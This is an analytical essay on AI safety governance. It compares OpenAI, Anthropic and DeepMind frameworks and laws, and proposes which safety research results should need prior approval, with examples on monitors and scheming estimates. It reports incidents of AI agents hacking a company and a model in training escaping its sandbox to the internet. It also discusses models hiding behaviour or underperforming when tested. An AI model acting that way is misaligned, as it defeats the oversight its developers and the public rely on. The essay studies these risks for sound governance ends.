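OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in its April 2025 version. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. If a model reaches Critical while still in development, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees that decision. In August 2026, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework with stricter safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

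OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California law and the EU's code for AI developers. It sorts models into three tiers of risk. In cyber offence, for example, a Tier 1 model is about as useful to an attacker as public resources. A Tier 2 model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

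To place a model in a tier, OpenAI runs tests, each with a warning score set in advance. A low score can help rule out a higher tier. Because a high score does not prove that the model has reached that tier, staff also weigh other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and make what the company calls "a holistic judgment". If they find the remaining risk acceptable, they record their reasons and foreseeable conditions that might invalidate them.

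That record resembles the approved basis at a nuclear plant, except that OpenAI itself accepts it. The Safety Advisory Group advises on it, and outside experts also do so when OpenAI considers it appropriate.

OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then extended its rule about pausing after serious alerts from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools.

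A falsely reassuring result is harder to guard against. Suppose the warning score on a hacking test is 40%, and a model scores 30% because the testers gave it too little time, but would have scored 50% with more. The low score helps keep the model in a lower tier, where it faces weaker safeguards and probably less scrutiny. OpenAI tries to limit this problem by treating one round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do and adding safety margins, but the size of those margins is a matter of judgement.

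### Reviews of stages, training runs and single tasks

OpenAI requires safety reviews before internal and external deployment, and these depend on where a model will be deployed as well as what it can do. In November 2026, the company said each review considers whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

During research, OpenAI runs its models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) without live internet access. Once a model is in internal use, employees can connect it to the wider internet and to OpenAI's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on real-time monitoring.

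A change of stage makes a good trigger for review because it is easy to see. Nobody needs a test score to know that a model is about to get access to the company's code. But this trigger can miss important changes within a stage, such as a team relaxing the monitoring of a model that employees already use.

OpenAI is less clear about who takes part. It says its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so some decisions could go to neither.

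Training can cause harm before a model reaches any of these reviews. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to reach the internet. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. During the halt it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

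OpenAI aspired to make that documentation a safety case. It acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. Seven weeks later it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, but the listing alone doesn't show how close they come to the standard it had described.

In August 2026, according to Help Net Security, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards in smaller runs. That made the findings from the smaller runs decision-critical.

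OpenAI also controls individual research tasks through a central system called Control Room, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report from November 2026. Every task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. Before the model produces a response, the software running it must get permission from Control Room. If staff or an automated monitor has stopped the task, Control Room denies permission and output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, models used in frontier research cannot run until it recovers.

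This is a very fine-grained form of prior approval, although The Insider does not report who approves the justifications. But like the automated monitors, it guards against dangerous behaviour rather than false findings.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy relies on risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and its measures against them. Outside experts review some of these reports and can criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but Anthropic makes the decision.

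Anthropic also tracks how much AI is speeding up its research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, its policy defines a level of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the company has said it may soon reach. They cite an October 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems had probably contributed.

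Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold it set for itself therefore depends on a measurement, and a measurement error could delay whatever the policy requires next. It helps that an outsider made this measurement, but redactions hid most of the decisive evidence from readers.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels. If the level concerns the ability to do AI research, the company also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal use. A governance body within Google decides whether the safety case is adequate.

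None of the three companies' policies requires permission from outside the company before it trains or releases a model. What outsiders can do is examine and publish. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. A six-person team from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

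- training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

Apollo will therefore examine findings as well as models, and a decision to deploy could depend on any of the four. Apollo will publish its conclusions even if OpenAI dislikes them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some researchers say the assessors' access is much narrower than OpenAI had promised.

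### The decisions companies keep for people

Pistillo and colleagues found that AI companies have not made clear which decisions they will reserve for humans however capable their agents become. People such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the most consequential decisions, but a company can change a practice more easily than a public commitment. Anthropic has said it is considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" without saying which decisions.

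Pistillo and colleagues suggest a list for policymakers to start from:

- approving a costly pre-training run, the long first phase of a model's training;
- scaling up experiments;
- deploying a model inside or outside the company;
- weakening oversight of AI agents;
- using a saved version of a model as the basis for further development;
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment on the basis of risk assessments;
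- retiring or replacing models.

They also mention shutting down agents or training runs. The effects of these decisions could be severe or hard to reverse. Companies would name the decisions they reserve for humans and disclose any case in which an AI agent had made one anyway.

Including the weakening of oversight is especially useful, because developers can weaken oversight without changing the model's capabilities or its stage of deployment. A list of AI research tasks by Epoch AI, a research organisation, includes decisions such as which experiment to run next and whether to commit a lot of computing power to a project, but not whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

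"Scaling up experiments" would need a threshold, because going from 10 processors to 20 is scaling up, and sending every such step to senior staff would waste their time. The list also does not specify how independent the decision-maker should be. When a team leader approves their own team's proposal, a human has made the decision, but this does not count as prior approval.

### What the laws require

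AI laws also tend to regulate models and documents, and they mostly require disclosure. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to covering research results. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model the code covers, including their reasons for accepting the model's risks. They must update the report if they have grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined those reasons.

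A developer may have to update its report on a model after the model gets more training or access to new tools, or after evidence emerges that earlier tests were unreliable. For example, a report that relies on a hacking test might need updating if researchers discover that the model performs below its ability when it detects the test. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the changed version, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval.

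The EU rule applies once somebody knows that a result was wrong. Until then, a mistaken result that supports the report gives the developer no reason to update anything. Under the NRC's eighth criterion, by contrast, a more favourable calculation method may need approval even if nobody has found a fault in it.

California's main law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, so some safety results become public, but nobody has to approve them before the release.

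SB 53 leaves large developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure, so each company writes the screening test it applies to itself. The nuclear industry also helped write its screening guidance, but the NRC set the criteria.

This table compares the two regimes with three other US measures.

| Measure | Main requirement | Type | Does it reach research results? |
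|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Model reports, updated when the reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold | Disclosure to a regulator | Yes, if a result undermines the report |
| California SB 53 | Reports on new and "substantially modified" models | Public disclosure | Only those the developer summarises |
| New York RAISE Act | Written safety and security protocols | Disclosure | Only through those documents |
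| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of developers | Audit | Only as evidence for the auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Safety frameworks, independent verification and emergency powers | Disclosure and verification | Only as evidence for the verifiers |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal when Pistillo and colleagues wrote about it in November 2026. It would give the US Secretary of Commerce emergency authority that the government could use once it believed there was a grave danger. Unlike a rule requiring companies to ask before they act, this authority depends on the government noticing the danger first.

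An audit can show that a developer broke its own rules, and the prospect of one may make staff more careful. But unless the law makes a release wait for the auditor's answer, the audit happens after the change has gone ahead, as an NRC inspection does. Lawsuits come even later. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that its poor safeguards created a public nuisance and violated the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

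The British government does not require prior approval either. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. A month later, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The gaps it identified in UK regulation include safety evidence before release, independent checks of safety claims, controls on training and internal deployment, and a power to stop.

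OpenAI has proposed that developers agree on shared limits at which a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building anything more capable. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's 30 November post, notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit or the evidence needed to pass it. It adds that an agreement would have to name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause.

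### Unannounced changes to the safety frameworks

Nuclear plants and device makers screen changes against an approved basis. AI developers have their published frameworks instead, which are a weaker substitute because they describe a company's procedures and thresholds in general terms and the company can rewrite them itself.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies revise their safety frameworks without making the changes clear. The study collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments to see which the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved elsewhere or added. A change counted as material if it altered who had to act, what or how much the commitment covered, what triggered it, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what had to happen as a result.

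For eight of the pairs, the developer had published an account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu asked whether somebody who read only that account would learn of each material change. Some changes were silent, meaning that the account did not mention them at all. Others were partly announced: the account mentioned the commitment or its general type, but not what had happened to it. This gives a strict and a lenient measure:

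strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Of 392 material changes, 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both, is 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30%. The table shows the results for the three companies discussed above.

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate |
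|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |

Leaving out additions, 75% of the material changes across all twelve pairs weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. On the strict measure, companies made 70% of these changes without a clear announcement, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

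The 75% figure does not show that the companies became less safe. A company may drop a commitment because it was unworkable or something better replaced it. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, though excluding these mixed cases only lowers the share to 70%. The study also does not show that anyone hid changes on purpose.

The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude models did much of it under Zhu's direction, and no other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50, they often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or partly announced. The overall strict rate for that sample was 58% in the original coding and 52% and 55% in the recodings, so the broad finding seems more reliable than any exact percentage. Human coders would still be better, or at least models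 from a company whose framework was not in the study.

Some of the changes affect what triggers a review. DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that speeds up research and development at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". It later removed the number and the fixed baseline, changing the wording to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", while its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

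The choice of baseline matters. Suppose research speeds up by 30% a year after 2024. By the third year it would be running at 1.3³, or about 2.2 times the 2020–2024 rate, past the old example of 2x. But if staff read "historical rates" as the previous year's rate, they would find an acceleration of only 30% each year and might never decide that the model had crossed the threshold. The new wording allows but doesn't require that reading. Metal-on-metal hips could drift in the same way when each new design was compared with an earlier one.

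Anthropic removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards when it moved to version 3.0 of its safety policy, and did not mention the removal in its account of the revision. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the next version of its policy kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI did not include this in its list of 12 changes.

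Current law does not require a full list of such changes. Zhu reports that a large developer in California that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the EU code must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can meet both duties with a general statement, for example that it has made its safeguard requirements more flexible. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the California law took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it. So few revisions are weak evidence of the law's effect, but there is no sign of an improvement.

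Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would also satisfy the duty. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu checked one of these redlines and found that it showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries left two unclear. But a redline does not show which edits matter, and a developer could hide one important change among hundreds of trivial ones.

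Old versions also have to remain available. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the first three from its website, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. An auditor who has only the latest version will judge the company against its current promises, including any it has quietly weakened.

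## Which AI safety results would count as decision-critical

Nuclear licensees and device makers use written questions to screen changes. No AI company or law has such questions for research results, so the test below is illustrative. Its approved basis is a safety case that a reviewer outside the team has accepted. The closest published idea is in Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which sorts safety claims into four tiers. The top tier, for claims used to justify a deployment or governance decision, has the strictest evidence requirements.

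### An illustrative test

A result needs prior approval if the answer to any of these questions is yes. The examples are invented.

| Question | Nearest existing rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would a pending high-stakes decision change if the result were false? | None | A test score is the main reason for releasing a model |
| 2. Does it replace a method of evaluation that the safety case relies on? | The NRC's eighth criterion | An AI grader takes over from human graders |
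| 3. Does it support weakening a safeguard? | The FDA's software question about safeguards | A study finds that monitoring half of an agent's sessions is enough |
| 4. Does it reveal a type of failure that the safety case does not analyse? | The NRC's criteria on new accidents and malfunctions | An agent leaves hidden notes for later copies of itself |
| 5. Does it raise an estimated risk by more than a stated amount? | The NRC's criteria on minimal increases | A model's score on a hacking test rises from 30% to 36% |

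Whoever writes the safety case has to list the decision it supports, the accepted tests, the assumed safeguards, the failures it covers and the size of each estimated risk. If one of these is missing, engineers have nothing to compare a new result with. Engineers had the same problem at nuclear plants whose safety reports were out of date.

The nuclear and device rules have no close counterpart to the first question. A result can become decision-critical without itself changing, so the developer has to ask this question again whenever somebody cites the result.

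The other four carry over fairly well. The second and third mostly cover good news, such as a faster test or evidence that less monitoring would be enough, and they apply even if the developer is right. The fourth and fifth cover bad news. Nobody should need permission to add protections in response to bad news, so the developer could tighten its safeguards at once, much as some device makers can add a stronger warning before the FDA finishes its review. But it would need approval to continue under the old safety case.

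### Where the analogy breaks

The fifth question is the hardest to apply because answering it requires an estimate of the risk. A nuclear licensee can compare a calculated radiation dose with a regulatory limit, but AI safety has no such limit. Navaie explains that one would be hard to set because there are no records of how often advanced systems fail, the systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways they might fail. Navaie cites the aircraft design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but only as an analogy.

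A developer could apply the question to a test score instead. Suppose the accepted safety case gives a model's success rate as 30% on 200 hacking tasks, and the stated amount is 5 percentage points. The developer compares each new score with 30% until a reviewer accepts a new safety case, so small increases can't add up unnoticed.

Chance will sometimes trigger this rule. If the model's true success rate is 30%, a rerun will come out above 35% about one time in 20. If the stated amount were 2 points, an unchanged model would exceed it in about a quarter of reruns, and reviewers might start to ignore the alerts. With 2,000 tasks, that share would fall to about one in 40.

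Even a precise score is little help in estimating the chance of a disaster, because nobody knows how many real attacks correspond to a model completing a few more tasks. Without a usable estimate of that chance, the developer could follow the FDA's advice on software and judge by severity alone. A result that bears on a possible catastrophe would then go to the reviewer, however unlikely the catastrophe seemed.

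AI models may also behave better when tested. Unlike a pump, a capable model might recognise a test and hide what it would otherwise do. Navaie warns that an apparent pass may itself be evidence of deception. This is more workable if read to mean that a pass counts for little until somebody has shown that the test can catch a model that is hiding its behaviour to pass. Taken literally, the warning would make testing pointless, because a pass and a fail would both count against the model.

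### The August 2026 study of automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on AI agents that looked for ways to train ten known faults out of language models. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees |
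| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
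| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Does what scores well instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read one another's results and build on them.

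The score on each benchmark (a standard test) is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean, which penalises a method that does poorly on one of them. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps gives an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

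Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced almost every failure under Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another.

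For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and spent up to eight hours on each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not direct. The human participants could not revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

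Anthropic's comparison for deception, in which the agents closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%, needs similar care. The 85% averages the agents' best results over several runs, but the 20% averages all the human ideas. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' results, since Anthropic says the best AI method did only 20% better than that idea.

Another trial was closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the 65% is weaker evidence than a score on a hidden benchmark, because it comes from the same Petri audit that Sonnet 5 used to choose its solution.

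The study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they checked for side effects only in maths, general knowledge and instruction-following. Those checks were loose, because with 200 or 300 questions per test, a method could pass despite a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten selected methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for deception. Yet Anthropic's summary says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

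The paper's claims became more cautious between versions. In an earlier version, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in their results that the selected methods preserve general capability. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and weakens the capability claim to "largely preserves". A developer that had copied the earlier wording into a safety case would now be relying on a claim the researchers have softened.

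### One method, routed twice

Whether the agents' best method for deception would go for prior approval depends on how a developer used it. The agents developed the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. When asked plainly for the capital of Australia, this model gives Canberra. But it may give Sydney if a user offers a tip for that answer or asks it to continue a passage that names Sydney as the capital.

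The method trains the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. Some training examples come in pairs that differ only in whether they contain a true or a false statement. This teaches the model to correct falsehoods without contradicting true statements. The method closed 82% of the gap.

As a finding about Gemma-2-2B, this result doesn't need prior approval. No high-stakes decision or safeguard depends on it, and the benchmarks haven't changed. It doesn't reveal a new type of failure or raise a risk estimate. If the true figure is 60% instead of 82%, some researchers may waste their time. Because the answer to all five questions is no, the developer records its reasons and leaves the result available for retrospective audit.

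Suppose the developer wants to train its next production model this way. It plans to say in the safety case that the model reports honestly on its own work, and to have people check half as many of those reports. The result needs approval under the first question, because the release depends on it, and under the third, because it would be used to justify less checking. The fifth might also apply, because if the production model's ability to follow instructions declined as much as the small model's did, it might more often ignore an order such as "do not touch the live database".

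A reviewer would have reasons to doubt that the method would work on the production model. For deception, the larger model in the study was only 4.5 times the size of Gemma-2-2B. In the Opus 4.8 trial, Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not propose new training methods, so the trial did not test this one. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents' best method from the weak-to-strong experiment gave no statistically significant improvement in production training of Claude Sonnet 4.

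The reviewer could ask for a trial on the production model, new deception tests after reinforcement learning, and a separate check that the model still obeys safety instructions. These requests would be excessive for a finding about Gemma-2-2B alone.

### Three invented results

A programmer discovers that the script for the hacking test counts some successes as failures because it mishandles blank lines. The fix makes the script match its documentation, so it doesn't replace an accepted method, and the programmer can install it without approval. But when the team rescores the old runs, the model's successes rise from 60 of 200 tasks to 72, or from 30% to 36%. This 6-point increase exceeds the stated 5-point threshold, so the new score needs review.

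A fix that lowered the score to 24% would trigger the first question once somebody used the lower score to justify a release, but it would not trigger the fifth.

**An AI-designed replacement for a deception test.** An AI agent designs a test that takes an hour instead of a day. Whatever scores the test produces, the developer must send it for approval under the second question before using it in the safety case. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to review such a test early in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which is that once agents start optimising their work against a flawed measure, the flaw spreads to everything they build on it. AI-designed tests may also contain mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as a file named "scheming_test.py" that reveals to the model that it is being tested.

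The August study shows that a single test can mislead. One team of agents worked against only one prompt injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. A reviewer could try the new deception test on models that researchers have trained to deceive, and ask the developer to keep running the old test alongside it for a while.

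**A report of "no evidence of sabotage".** An AI monitor reads records of 3,000 sessions in which agents did safety research, and finds no sabotage. How reassuring this is depends on how much sabotage the monitor would catch. If the sessions are a fair sample, the highest rate of sabotage that fits the result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

3 ÷ (number of sessions × share of sabotage caught)

With a perfect monitor, the limit would be 0.1% of sessions. With a monitor that catches 30%, it would be about 0.33%, or ten sessions in 3,000. If nobody has measured the share the monitor catches, the report supports no limit. Navaie describes the underlying mistake as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

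The report can stay with the team if it is a routine weekly note. It needs approval if someone cites it as a reason to let agents change code without human review, and the reviewer should then ask how many of the planted cases the monitor found. If the monitor had discovered a new type of sabotage, the result would go to the reviewer under the fourth question, even with no decision pending.

### How plausible results can add up to a false assurance

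The test so far considers each result separately. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that a developer could be badly wrong about a model's safety even if every individual result looked sound and no agent sabotaged its research.

Researchers can't release a powerful model and wait to see whether it causes a disaster, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what this evidence implies about the powerful model. That judgement can't be checked against a known answer, and people often make systematic errors on such questions. Agents that learn from human approval will therefore tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

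The developer then combines the evidence from the studies. Any study could be wrong, and several can be wrong for the same reason. The agents may share training data, the reviewers may share biases, and the experiments may share assumptions. If the developer treats the studies as independent, it will be too confident. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the error, but here the developer might release a dangerous model first.

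Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To see how much this could matter, suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. Ten studies then find no signs of this. Each study would miss a scheming model half the time, and none would ever flag a model that isn't scheming.

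If the studies fail independently, the chance that all ten would miss a scheming model is 1 in 1,024. The developer can then lower its estimate from 20% to about 0.02%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case none of the studies could detect scheming. The chance that all ten would miss it is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (1 ÷ 1,024) ≈ 0.101

and the estimate falls only to about 2.5%, which is a hundred times higher. Ten more studies based on the same theory would barely change it. One study that did not depend on the theory would roughly halve it, even if that study was no better than the others at detecting scheming.

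Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often AI-produced studies fail together, so the real effect could be much smaller or larger. The August study offers some indirect support. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used the same basic technique. For jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues started five agents from five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. Methods that share a technique don't necessarily share an error, but one error in the technique can affect many results. Human researchers also share theories and habits, and no direct comparison has yet shown that AI research is worse in this respect.

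### Reviewing results as a group

The first question has a gap when studies share errors. Suppose the developer will release the model only if it estimates the chance of scheming at below 1%. It treats the ten studies as independent and estimates 0.02%. If any one study were worthless, the other nine would still give about 0.05%, and the developer would still release the model. The answer to the first question is therefore no for every study, so none of the ten is reviewed, even though the release depends entirely on them.

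The developer can close this gap by asking the question about whatever the results have in common:

1. List what each result in the safety case depends on, including its theory, data, code and tests, and the AI model that did the work.
2. Choose one of these dependencies and set aside every result that relies on it.
3. Check whether the remaining evidence still supports the decision.
4. If it does not, send the dependency for prior approval together with those results.

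In the example, setting aside the theory removes all ten studies and returns the estimate to 20%, so the theory needs approval. The reviewer can focus on one assumption instead of ten papers. If the review reduced the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1%, the estimate would fall to about 0.3%, which is low enough for release.

The AI model that did the work is a harder dependency to review. If one model produced nearly all the studies, excluding them would leave almost nothing, and no reviewer could certify that the model never makes mistakes. A practical solution would be to have people or another company's model repeat the most important studies.

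Small changes in separate results can also combine into a larger one, even if the results don't share an error. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempted attacks and a monitor misses 20% of the successful ones, so 6% of attempts succeed unnoticed. New results then raise the success rate to 34% and the miss rate to 24%. Neither increase exceeds 5 percentage points, but 8.2% of attempts now succeed unnoticed, over a third more than before. The developer should therefore recalculate the whole safety case at fixed intervals, as operators of plants licensed under Part 53 must do for their safety margins.

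Group review can miss dependencies that nobody has listed, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that some don't show up even when researchers compare results in pairs. For example, three tests might each have an even chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, all three are wrong one time in eight. If the number of wrong tests is always one or three, with each possible combination equally likely, the errors of any two tests still look unrelated, but all three are wrong one time in four.

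Dependencies can also become important suddenly. For example, several studies may assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training, and they would all fail if a new model learned how. The developer should repeat the group check whenever such an assumption comes into doubt.

Bowkis and colleagues object to having an agent pick a few key papers as the basis for the safety case, because the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice. A routing rule has a similar weakness, because it also relies on somebody's judgement about which results matter.

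### Is every unchallenged claim a single point of failure?

Navaie argues that researchers must treat "every unchallenged safety claim as a potential single point of failure". People rarely try to break published findings, so a claim that passes a quick review can become accepted and support later work. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share citing such a check could be as high as about 28%.

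The illustrative test works only if the developer knows what its decisions depend on, which is a serious objection to letting most results go ahead without approval. At San Onofre, the faulty flow calculation mattered more than anything Edison sent to the NRC, but nobody found it through the screening questions.

Like the proposal to send only decision-critical results for prior approval, Navaie's tiers reserve the most scrutiny for claims that important decisions depend on. Under these tiers, researchers doing exploratory work need only label their conjectures, keep a simple record of uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim is a single point of failure only if a decision would fail without it, and the group check is a way to look for such claims.

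The two approaches still differ on the Gemma-2-2B result. Under Navaie's second-highest tier, a claim that a method reduces deceptive failures needs independent replication or an attempt to break it, even if nobody plans to use the method. Navaie's rule seems better for the main claims of published papers, since other researchers may build on them before anyone writes a safety case. The replication could happen after publication, so it need not delay the work.

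Extending that rule to all 1,601 methods in the August study would be much harder to justify. Rerunning the training would take only about 800 hours on a single processor, but a rerun would not show whether the benchmarks measure deception properly. Judging that takes expert attention, which is much scarcer than computing time.

Navaie also wants a lottery to decide which claims get independent checks, so that a lab can't steer checkers away from its weak ones. But the lottery covers only the top two tiers, so a lab could keep a claim out by labelling it ordinary research. Including screened-out results would remove that loophole, but a lottery that checked 1% of results would still miss any particular misrouted result 99% of the time. Navaie's objection still holds for claims whose importance nobody has recognised, because neither the group check nor a small lottery is likely to find them.

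## Who decides which results count, and who checks the decision

The illustrative test works only if the person who answers its questions understands the research, answers before anyone relies on the result, and gains nothing by answering "no". Hardly anyone meets all three conditions. The team that did the research usually meets the first two but not the third. Most other people who could answer have less to gain from a "no", but they know less about the research or take longer to answer.

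### Five possible deciders

The speeds in this table are guesses, because nobody has run the whole scheme for AI safety research.

| Decider | Knowledge | Speed | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The research team | Knows the result and its weak points best | Minutes | Wants to get on with its work |
| A separate committee in the company | Knows which decisions are coming, but relies on the team's account of the result | Days | Reports to executives who want the release |
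| A regulator's fixed list | Reflects what the regulator knew when it wrote the list | Minutes, unless somebody disputes an entry | The regulator gains nothing from a release |
| A regulator that can call in any result | Knows only about results that reach it | Weeks or months | Faces blame for accidents, but also for delays |
| A licensed outside verifier | Can learn from several companies, if they give it access | Days or weeks | Depends on who chooses and pays it |

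The team may never hear that somebody has cited its result in a safety case, so whoever writes the safety case is better placed to say whether a decision depends on the result. The team can still say whether a test or a risk estimate has changed.

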